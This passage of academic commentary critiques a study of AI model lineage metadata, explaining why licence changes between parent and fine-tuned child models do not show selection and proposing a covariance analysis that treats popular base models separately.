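The metadata contain little information about behaviour, so they cannot show whether a trait such as generosity with refunds is heritable. A model may have a new licence and still answer every question exactly as its parent did. The metadata also omit any relationship that a developer did not record, and changes to the website's forms can look like changes in the models.

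Laufer and colleagues plausibly attribute the trends to pressure from the market and from developers' habits, but a consistent change between parent and child models is not selection. A permissive licence could become more common because developers switch to it when they fine-tune a model, or because models that already have it attract more fine-tuning. The licence changes measure only the first process. Measuring the second requires the covariance between a model's licence and its number of children, which researchers can calculate from the public dataset. They would need to treat popular base models separately, because one company's decision to release a good model under a permissive licence could produce most of that covariance.
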